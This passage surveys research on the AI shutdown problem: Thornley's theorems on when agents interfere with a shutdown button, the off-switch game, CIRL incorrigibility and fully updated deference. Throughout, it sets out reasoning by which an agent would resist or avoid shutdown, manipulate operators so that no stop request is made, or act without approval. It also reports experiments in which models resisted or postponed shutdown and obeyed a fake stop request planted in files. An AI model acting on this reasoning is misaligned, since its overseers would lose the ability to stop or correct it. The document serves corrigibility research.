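- *Leave*: it leaves the button alone, and people have full control of it.
- *Prevent*: it tries to stop people from pressing the button, which lowers the chance of a press.
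- *Cause*: it tries to bring about a press, which raises the chance.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a press at 10% if it chooses Prevent, 50% if it chooses Leave and 90% if it chooses Cause. Only the order of these figures matters, not their exact values. After a press the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it keeps running. Its choice affects only these odds, so trying to prevent a press takes no time or energy away from its work.

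A reader of an online version of the paper objected that a good agent should make a press less likely, since people have little reason to stop a machine that works well. An agent built to hold the chance of a press constant might stir up fears about AI safety to offset its own good work, or replace its human overseers with a random number generator. Thornley agreed that nobody should want such an agent. But in a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can change only the chance of a press, not the quality of its work, and he wants it to have no preference among the three options there.

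### The First Theorem

The theorem has six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers the stairs to the lift, it still does when somebody opens a ramp.
2. *Backward Induction.* The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would do, or what would happen to it, in each situation that might come next, and it judges its present options accordingly. A robot that expects to buy milk if the shop is open and to go home if it is closed treats the trip as a gamble between those two results.
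3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button. Suppose two trajectories are identical except that in one it tried to block the button and in the other it didn't. It ranks them equally. It may still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between things the agent likes equally makes no difference to it. If it likes red and blue cars equally, then a 10% chance of a red car and a 40% chance of a blue one is as good as 30% and 20%, provided the other 50% is the same in both cases.
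5. *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. An agent that likes ten facts at least as much as eight, and eight at least as much as five, likes ten at least as much as five.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. If it would rather find ten facts than five, it would rather have a 60% chance of ten than a 40% chance, with five as the consolation prize.

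Let U be what the agent expects if it keeps running and P what it expects if somebody presses the button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause.

The proof first shows that we can treat the three versions of U as one, and likewise for P. There are three of each because a trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so a future reached through Prevent differs from one reached through Leave, but only in that action. By condition 3, the agent doesn't care about this difference between trajectories, and by condition 4, it doesn't care about it between lotteries. By transitivity, if the agent prefers one version of U to the matching version of P, it prefers every version of U to its match.

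By Backward Induction, the agent regards its three options as gambles between U and P. Prevent gives it a 90% chance of U, Leave gives it 50%, and Cause gives it 10%. If it prefers U, then by Better Chances it prefers Prevent to the other two options. It never chooses an action when it prefers another, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers P, it chooses Cause by the same reasoning. If it has no preference between U and P, Better Chances implies that it has none among the three options, which is the result Thornley hoped for.

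This works only if Better Chances requires the agent to strictly prefer a higher chance of the result it prefers. If the condition required only that a higher chance be no worse, an agent could prefer U to P and still be indifferent among the three options.

The theorem allows preferential gaps, but the fourth condition makes it less general than it looks. That condition resembles the Independence axiom of standard expected utility theory, and Thornley chose it because it is slightly weaker. He later conceded that the difference isn't significant, since almost every decision theory that anyone defends satisfies both or violates both.

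### The Second Theorem

An agent that rarely had a preference between shutting down and staying on would rarely interfere with its shutdown button. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness. Completeness rules out preferential gaps by requiring that, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

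Suppose such an agent has no preference between X and Y. Because it has no gaps, it must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, it then prefers any lottery that is better than X to Y as well. In the same way, anything worse than X is worse than Y, anything better than Y is better than X, and anything worse than Y is worse than X. These four claims make up the theorem, and they imply that even the slightest improvement to X or Y would make the agent prefer the improved option.

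Thornley illustrates this with an agent trained to discover facts. To be useful, it must prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least when the running time is the same. Suppose it can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short trajectory, which ends early because somebody presses the button, or a long one. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between 5 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one. It must then prefer 4 or 5 facts in a long trajectory to 5 in a short one, and 5 in a short one to 0, 1 or 2 in a long one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, and each long one with at most one short one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either that the button is pressed or that it stays unpressed, and it has a reason to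 shift the odds wherever it can.

This is Thornley's trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. If an agent distinguishes n levels of success in this way, it can lack a preference in at most 1/n of pairs. An agent that counted facts from 0 to 100 could lack a preference in about 1% of pairs, and one that recognised only success and failure could lack one in half. Many bounded tasks are either done or not done, but this helps less than these figures imply, because an agent that wants its task done also prefers a 90% chance of success to an 80% chance. It therefore distinguishes many lotteries even if it recognises only two results.

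Thornley calls the example's pattern "unduly precise", since a useful agent might make a few exceptions to preferring more facts. A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts pairs of trajectories but doesn't show which pairs an agent will face in practice. A designer could try to ensure that the agent faces only the ties, as the correction term in utility indifference was meant to do.

### The Third Theorem

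The discussion so far has assumed that interfering with the button uses no resources. In practice, it would usually take time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its work. The Third Theorem suggests that an agent patient enough to be useful will often be willing to give up these resources to interfere with the button, so losing them may not deter it.

Thornley gives each step of a trajectory a number for how well the agent achieves its goals in that step. For the fact-finding agent, this can be the number of facts it finds. He assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Under Pareto Indifference, the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same numbers at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both or in neither. The agent therefore cares only about these numbers and when, if ever,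 the button is pressed.

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care what order the numbers come in. The theorem needs much less than this. Consider an agent that would find 10 facts in the first step and 10 in the second. It counts as patient in this case if two things are true:

- it would rather find 8 facts and then 15, because the later gain outweighs the early loss
- it would rather keep its 10 and 10 than find 12 and then 5, because the later loss outweighs the early gain

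An agent that was never patient in this sense would always take whatever it could get in the next step. A step is only the interval between the agent's actions, so Thornley expects that such an agent would not be very useful.

The patient agent ranks "8 then 15" above "10 then 10", and "10 then 10" above "12 then 5". Now add a trajectory in which it finds 10 facts and then somebody shuts it down. By Completeness, this trajectory must have a place somewhere in the ranking:

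- If it ranks below "10 then 10", it also ranks below "8 then 15". The agent would give up two facts in the first step to avoid the shutdown.
- If it ranks above "10 then 10", it also ranks above "12 then 5". The agent would give up two facts in the first step to be shut down.
- If it ties with "10 then 10", both results follow.

The more patient an agent is, the larger the early loss it will accept for a given later gain. A more patient agent will therefore sacrifice more now to control whether somebody presses the button later. But an agent also needs patience to be useful, since most worthwhile projects involve early costs. This tension is the second of Thornley's trade-offs.

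His own example shows how large the sacrifice can be. The agent would rather find nothing now and 101 facts in the next step than 50 facts now and nothing in the next step, which takes little patience. It also doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or runs for one more step, finds nothing and then shuts down. So it considers finding 50 facts and shutting down as good as finding 50, then none, and then shutting down, and it prefers finding none and then 101 to either. It would therefore give up the 50 facts, along with all the resources it would have used to find them, to avoid a shutdown in the next step and find 101 facts.

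The proof compares whole trajectories, so it shows how much the agent would be willing to sacrifice to interfere with the shutdown button, but not how much it would have to sacrifice. If people could always make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept, it would leave the button alone. But an agent that can mislead its operators in a sentence or two may have to give up very little.

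One reader of the online version wrote that the Second Theorem is a well-known and easy fact about complete and transitive preferences, and that the Third is little more than common sense: an agent that is ever willing to give something up early for a later gain will see staying on as a gain or a loss, and will give something up to secure or avoid it. Thornley accepted that the theorems were slow and detailed but thought the detail useful. Working on the ideas behind the Second and Third Theorems first led him to consider incomplete preferences as a solution.

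### Which condition could a designer break?

Thornley intended the theorems as a guide for designers. Designers can't be more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than they are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

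| Condition | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that help? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | Hard to see how, since the agent wouldn't think even one step ahead | Beside the point |
| Better Chances | Hard to see how, since it seems necessary for sensible action under uncertainty | Beside the point |
| Transitivity | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
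| Option Set Independence | Perhaps | Some promise, but known faults |
| Completeness | Open | Open |
| Patience | Only by making the agent less useful | In part |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Perhaps | In part |

Thornley suggests that utility indifference already violates Option Set Independence. In his example, the agent can avoid shutdown and get a utility of 1 (A), shut down now (B), or avoid shutdown and get a utility of 2 (C). If only A and B are available, the correction term makes shutting down worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. If C is also available, shutting down is worth 2, so the agent prefers B to A. Adding C changes the agent's preference between A and B, which Option Set Independence rules out.

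The reader wasn't convinced, because before any button press, an agent with Soares and colleagues' correction term acts like an ordinary maximiser with an odd belief, and such an agent's preferences don't depend on what other options are available. The disagreement seems to be about what the correction depends on. In Thornley's example it depends on the best option available, whereas in Soares and colleagues' formula it depends on the action the agent has already taken. Either way, the method still has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

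Two designs each drop one of the other conditions. One is an impatient agent, which would sacrifice less to control its button but would also do less useful work. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead drops Completeness and proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

### Training an agent to leave the button alone

The most obvious condition to challenge is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. If training made an agent dislike interfering with its button, the agent would have what Thornley calls a terminal reason to leave it alone, one that doesn't depend on what the agent would lose by interfering. The First Theorem would not apply to such an agent. The Third might not apply either, because Pareto Indifference also takes no account of whether the agent has interfered, unless the numbers for each step already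 reflect its dislike.

Engineers might train the agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and give it a lower reward when it blocks the person than when it doesn't. After enough rounds, the agent reliably lets the person through, and the engineers conclude that it has learned an aversion to interfering.

An agent trained not to interfere with its shutdown button may have learned to avoid only specific kinds of interference. A powerful agent could keep people from pressing the button by hiding behaviour they wouldn't like, misleading them with bad arguments, or making promises or threats. It could also persuade other agents to block the button, build a decoy, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Engineers could train against each of these methods, but the agent would behave the same way in training whether it had learned a general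 aversion to interference or a list of specific aversions. Thornley thought that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which the agent had learned. He also thought that a list was a real possibility, because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulation.

The narrowness matters because, by the Third Theorem, a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice a good deal to find methods that aren't on the list, if any exist. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection to penalties for deception.

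The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose an agent dislikes interfering with its button as much as it would dislike losing 1,000 facts. If interference never gains it more than 200 facts in training, it will leave the button alone there. Once in use, it may discover that interfering would let it run for another month and gain a million facts. It would then interfere, even though its preferences hadn't changed, because the gain would be larger than any it met in training and would outweigh its aversion.

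*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, cites one answer to this problem. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argued in 2025 that the utility gap against evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than the utilities of the agent's tasks. No opportunity could then outweigh the aversion to evading shutdown. But if the aversion is defined over the wrong set of actions, making it infinitely strong does not extend it to the actions it misses. It could also paralyse the agent, because almost any action has some small chance of counting as interference, and no amount of useful work could make up for that.

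Thornley claims that people could not be confident that a trained aversion would hold. None of this proves that it will fail, and he allows that it might form part of a solution.

A reader proposed the broader target of training the agent to follow instructions, including "stop". The agent would only have to work out what a person meant by a request, which is far easier than working out what is good for humanity. It could also summarise its plans and ask for approval before doing anything drastic. Thornley agreed that an agent trained successfully to follow instructions would be shutdownable. He thought the hard part would be making instruction-following the agent's final goal, since an agent can understand an instruction without wanting to carry it out.

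### What changes when somebody asks the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that agents may care about instructions more than Thornley's argument allows. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it once Thorstad tells him to. The first preference is unconditional, and the second is conditional on the order. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in a shutdown-influencing state has yet asked the agent to do anything.

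Thorstad criticizes the use of the theorem in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so he considers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to one. In those cases, the agent must shut down when somebody asks it to and must not try to prevent the request. He drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an agent on course for catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

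He adds a step to the shutdown-influencing state. Before the agent chooses among Leave, Prevent and Cause, a person may ask it to shut down. This request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent values continuing to work at 100 and shutting down at 50. After hearing the request, it concludes that continuing has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster, which it values at −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent prefers to shut down.

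This is compatible with the First Theorem. Thornley's definition also covers cases where people have already asked for a shutdown, so the theorem applies to whatever the agent prefers after the request. Since the agent now prefers shutdown, it chooses Cause. That would break Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed, but it is harmless if people have already asked for a shutdown, and it is what Thorstad wants. His summary of the theorem uses the weaker version of Better Chances, but his objection doesn't depend on this.

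The result depends on how alarming the request is. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 10%, continuing is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, and it still chooses Prevent. The operators of a task-limited AI will often want to stop it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as having ordered the wrong shade of pink, and a request like that gives the agent little reason to value continuing less.

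Thorstad also argues that a request changes what the agent's actions mean. Blocking the button after somebody has asked for a shutdown defies that person. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't rank this equally with complying, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, as Thorstad notes. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this agent. Thornley had in effect already identified this way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Thorstad relies on a general concern for people's wishes instead of a specially trained aversion.

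An agent like this might still try to avoid being asked to stop. Suppose it values working without interruption at 100, stopping when asked at 50, and defying a request at −1,000. It will obey every request it receives, but it does best if nobody makes one, so it gains by hiding anything that might worry its operators.

Thorstad's second requirement rules out such behaviour, but his enriched state can't be used to test for it, because the person decides whether to make the request before the agent acts. An agent might leave people free to ask if it expected to learn something valuable from them, but whether it did so would then depend on how much it trusted their judgement. Or it might value their freedom to ask for its own sake. That would be a broader form of aversion to manipulation, and Thornley's doubts would apply to it too. A concern for human wishes that the agent had learned from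 direct orders might not extend to orders that people would have given if they had known more, and a large enough gain might still outweigh that concern.

Thorstad could reply that this asks for more certainty than the situation requires. He argues that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that cares so little about their wishes that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His example is his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. Engineers need to train a specific aversion to manipulation only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist, and Thornley's theorems don't show that it will be. Thorstad is right about this, because the theorems are conditional and don't estimate how likely a trained agent is to meet the conditions. Thornley's argument supports the claim that nobody can yet rule out resistance, which is weaker than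 the claim that resistance is likely.

Experiments suggest that requests to comply with shutdown have a strong effect on current models. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

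*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. The study inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of software work and noted how each model responded. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set.

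Compliance depended heavily on whether the models could check who was asking. In a smaller set of runs without signatures, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. The models quickest to stop could also be the easiest to fool. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop request in the files a model was reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

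Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not comply, which accounted for 61% of the failures to comply on recordings of real developers' conversations. Kimi K3 checked a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but asking to delay a shutdown for the sake of a task is the kind of trade-off that Thornley's theorems describe.

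These tests cover only goals the models received in their instructions, and an agent that had acquired some other goal in training might resist shutdown more. The tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would have had a perfect score.

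## Accepting shutdown because humans may know better

An agent's own goal may give it a reason to obey a stop request if it treats the request as evidence about what people want. Thorstad relied on this when he supposed that a request would lead an agent to assign disaster a higher probability. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley built an approach to AI safety on the same idea. They would give a machine the goal of satisfying a person's preferences, rather than a fixed goal such as fetching coffee, and it would have to learn those preferences partly by observing what the person does. Such a machine should have a reason to keep its off switch working, because somebody who reaches for the switch has probably noticed a mistake.

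### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- *Act*: it goes ahead without giving the human a chance to intervene, perhaps by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- *Switch off*: it shuts itself down, which is worth 0.
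- *Wait*: it proposes the action and lets the human decide. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing from staying on for its own sake. Suppose the human is rational and allows the action unless its payoff, U, is negative. Waiting for the human's decision then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting immediately yields U in both cases, and switching off yields 0 in both, so waiting is never worse than either. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

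*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

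This robot prefers to keep its switch working, whereas utility indifference at best left an agent with no preference about its button. The robot also has no incentive to switch itself off. But this works only because the human's decision depends on U. If the robot expected shutdowns to happen at random, waiting would be a gamble between acting and being off, so its expected value could never exceed that of the better option.

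### How reliable the human has to be

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the human allows it anyway:

- waiting: 10 × p(1 − e) − 10 × (1 − p)e = 10p − 10e
- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

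The robot therefore waits rather than acts only if e is less than 1 − p. (It prefers waiting to switching itself off only if e is less than p.)

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Value of waiting if the human errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
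| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

If the robot acts, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it defers only to a human who it thinks errs less often than that. This policy may be sensible when the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot, the kind people most need to stop, follows it too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The parameter β measures how erratic the human is, and the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact rule for this model: the robot waits if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Halving σ therefore shrinks that range to a quarter of its width. In the limit, a robot certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch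 problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, where a robot facing an imperfect human leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by exaggerating its uncertainty about what people want. A robot that gives too little weight to evidence about people's preferences will propose the wrong actions, and this problem is worse for a capable general-purpose machine because it has more actions to choose from.

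### Listening without obeying

The argument for waiting resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that a decision-maker never expects to do worse by taking free information. Neth points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such an agent sometimes avoids information in case it is misleading. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable, so a real machine could only approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating badly will, in some situations, expect to do better by refusing free information.

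Even an agent that meets all of Good's assumptions may not defer. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, again with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer misrepresents them with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the earlier example, a robot that was 90% sure tolerated an error rate of up to 10%. Rob is also 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, but he tolerates much less error because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a mistaken approval loses only 5.

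Error rates above 1.2% are easy to imagine. Rob might mishear Alice, and Alice might lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but then he would understand people too poorly to do many real jobs. If ε is 2%, Rob is still willing to hear Alice's answer, since listening has no downside, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. Deferring would give him the same information but require him to act on it, so a robot can value information about people's wishes without being willing to obey them.

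Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule Alice if her answer is more likely to be wrong than his own judgment, provided that Rob's prior (the beliefs he starts with about her preferences) is reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning can end very badly. For example, Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. A robot sufficiently sure that people would approve would carry it out without asking. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people's signals can mislead, designers must instead specify a good prior over those preferences, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard.

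### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides share the payoff from running the code:

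| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes when the system is version 2.0 and no when it is version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about code for version 2.0, which could crash the older system. This plan averages 1.75, but it means the assistant sometimes acts without approval, even though the user is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

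The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the user everything it has observed. Short of that, giving the user more information or the assistant more ways to send messages can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the user knows only the first digit. If the user knows the full version number, the best plan is to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

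Acting without approval benefits the user in these examples because the assistant has the right payoffs. An assistant with the wrong payoffs could follow the same policy and do harm, and the user would have trouble seeing the mistake because they lack the private information that justifies not asking. Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, and the original result also depends on this assumption. Nayebi has since proved a theorem about corrigible agents in a version of their game.

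### Machines that defer only when alone

An AI system that would defer to humans on its own can also stop deferring when there are other systems. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can act immediately or wait for its government. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, because it would then get 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. But if it expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it acts too. Both systems can therefore end up acting.

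Agents still defer if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values, however many agents there are. Small departures from this condition can stop them from deferring, and testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. When β and σ are both 1, a robot working alone waits if the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it would wait at 0.4. But if another robot is certain to act, and the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, the first robot's contribution is worth 0.55 and it acts without asking.

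### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The quality of the robot's reasoning depends on how accurately it models what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers get part of that model wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's framework for a machine that infers a person's goals from their behaviour and helps to achieve them.

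In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the human recommends an action. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the robot to score the −50 outcome as +54. The robot then scores the risky action higher in either case, and no recommendation can change its choice. The possible error leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even the best outcome is worth only 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

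Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button. The last column of this table refers to the numbered requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a combined utility function.

| Change to the design | Result | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| The human can order a shutdown | The faulty robot ignores the order | 1 (shut down when told) |
| The robot's program forces it to obey the order | The faulty robot shuts down, and the game is worth 0.9 on average | None in this game |
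| The program forces obedience, but the robot can avoid situations where the button works | The faulty robot avoids them | 2 and 4 (don't prevent a press; build only stoppable successors) |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it has no fault, so it does nothing useful | 3 (don't cause a press) |
| The reward for shutting down instead equals what the robot expects from continuing | The faulty robot avoids the button if this brings even a slight gain | 2 and 4 |

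The slight gain in the last row might come from using the button's parts for something else. This design is a simple form of utility indifference and fails for much the same reason as the versions discussed earlier.

Carey also considers a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The robot obeys the human for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the orders it receives. If the predictions are poor, it obeys permanently. This safeguard can fail if the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. During the trial, the human always orders the good action. The robot classifies both actions as the same, so its predictions appear perfect. It passes the test and performs the bad action from then on.

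A bug can ruin any design, but Carey still counts bugs against CIRL because a shutdown button is a last resort and shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that can override the robot's other decisions. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when its goals are wrong. Carey thinks this may be possible within CIRL, but he doesn't have a design that achieves it.

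### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An agent has a reason to defer while people can still teach it something about its goal. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it loses that reason and acts on its best estimate, as an agent with a fixed goal would.

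An agent that can foresee this may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. Suppose an AI thinks that three goals are equally likely to be what people want. Pursuing the right one is worth 100, and pursuing a wrong one is worth nothing. The AI compares three plans:

- guess now: about 33
- accept shutdown and let people pursue the right goal themselves, less effectively: 60
- avoid shutdown, study people until the right goal is clear, and then pursue it: 95, allowing 5 for the cost of the study

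The case for deference is that an unsure AI does better by shutting down than by guessing. But the third plan, to keep learning by watching people, is better still, so the AI resists shutdown while it is still unsure. Designers could try to make it believe that watching people won't teach it any more, but then it would also have no reason to treat an attempt to press the shutdown button as evidence.

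Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If one of these hypotheses is correct, the AI's resistance to shutdown may turn out well, since it will eventually do what people want. But all three may be wrong. In that case, when people try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it can conclude only that they would prefer one of the other two options. It learns that their favourite colour is red and fills the universe with red paperclips.

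Russell and Yudkowsky debated this objection in messages that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell replied that the paperclip AI starts out certain that people don't want any of the things they really want, and that nobody should build an AI with such a prior. An AI with a broader prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if it settled on a slightly wrong goal and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than they would be on their own. He also thought it was much easier to design an AI that searches for human values than to write those values down.

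Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, and that this is progress towards a sovereign AI. But he thought every rule anyone could currently state would leave the AI's final estimate far from what people value. An AI stops investigating when more evidence no longer seems worth gathering, and it may still be uncertain then. A perfect learning rule would produce a good sovereign, but people still couldn't switch it off. If the rule contained a mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone correct it.

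According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that people can't correct. Carey's sign error is a small example, because the robot's estimate of what the human wants may not approach the truth however much it observes. Russell may be right that good designers can avoid gross errors in the prior. That would be a reason to trust the AI's goals, but the off switch would still give little protection if they got the prior wrong.

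### Doing what people want and doing what they say

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines two properties that this debate tends to conflate. In its model, an agent first takes an action that may influence a human. The human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides how to respond. The paper measures the result by its value to the human, with zero as neutral.

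An agent has *shutdown alignment* if it always shuts down when the human's information implies that shutdown would be better for the human than continuing. It doesn't matter whether the human has asked. *Shutdown instructability* has three parts:

- *Obedience*: if the human requested shutdown, the agent and any subagents would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever the human's information implies that continuing would be worse.
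- *Caution*: the expected value to the human if the agent shuts down is at least zero. This stops the agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

The weak form of instructability requires the agent to obey only the requests the human actually makes, not every request the human might have made.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot whose policy is to manipulate its user, work out what they really want, and do the opposite of what they ask. It still stops whenever stopping would be better, so it has shutdown alignment, but it isn't instructable. If the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, this policy would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance remains at least as good as shutdown under any change in the human's values and behaviour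 that leaves vigilance intact. An agent that only has shutdown alignment may become worse than shutdown after such a change.

Every instructable agent also has shutdown alignment. The reverse holds, in the weak form, if the agent meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't shut down in every case.
2. Its own decision reliably determines whether it and its subagents shut down.
3. If the human may request shutdown, or may fail to request it when necessary, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is the better option.
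4. It is cautious.

The third condition matters most. A shutdown-aligned agent must never continue when it should stop. If it can't tell for itself whether it should stop, it can continue safely only by making sure that the human would object if necessary, and by stopping if the human does.

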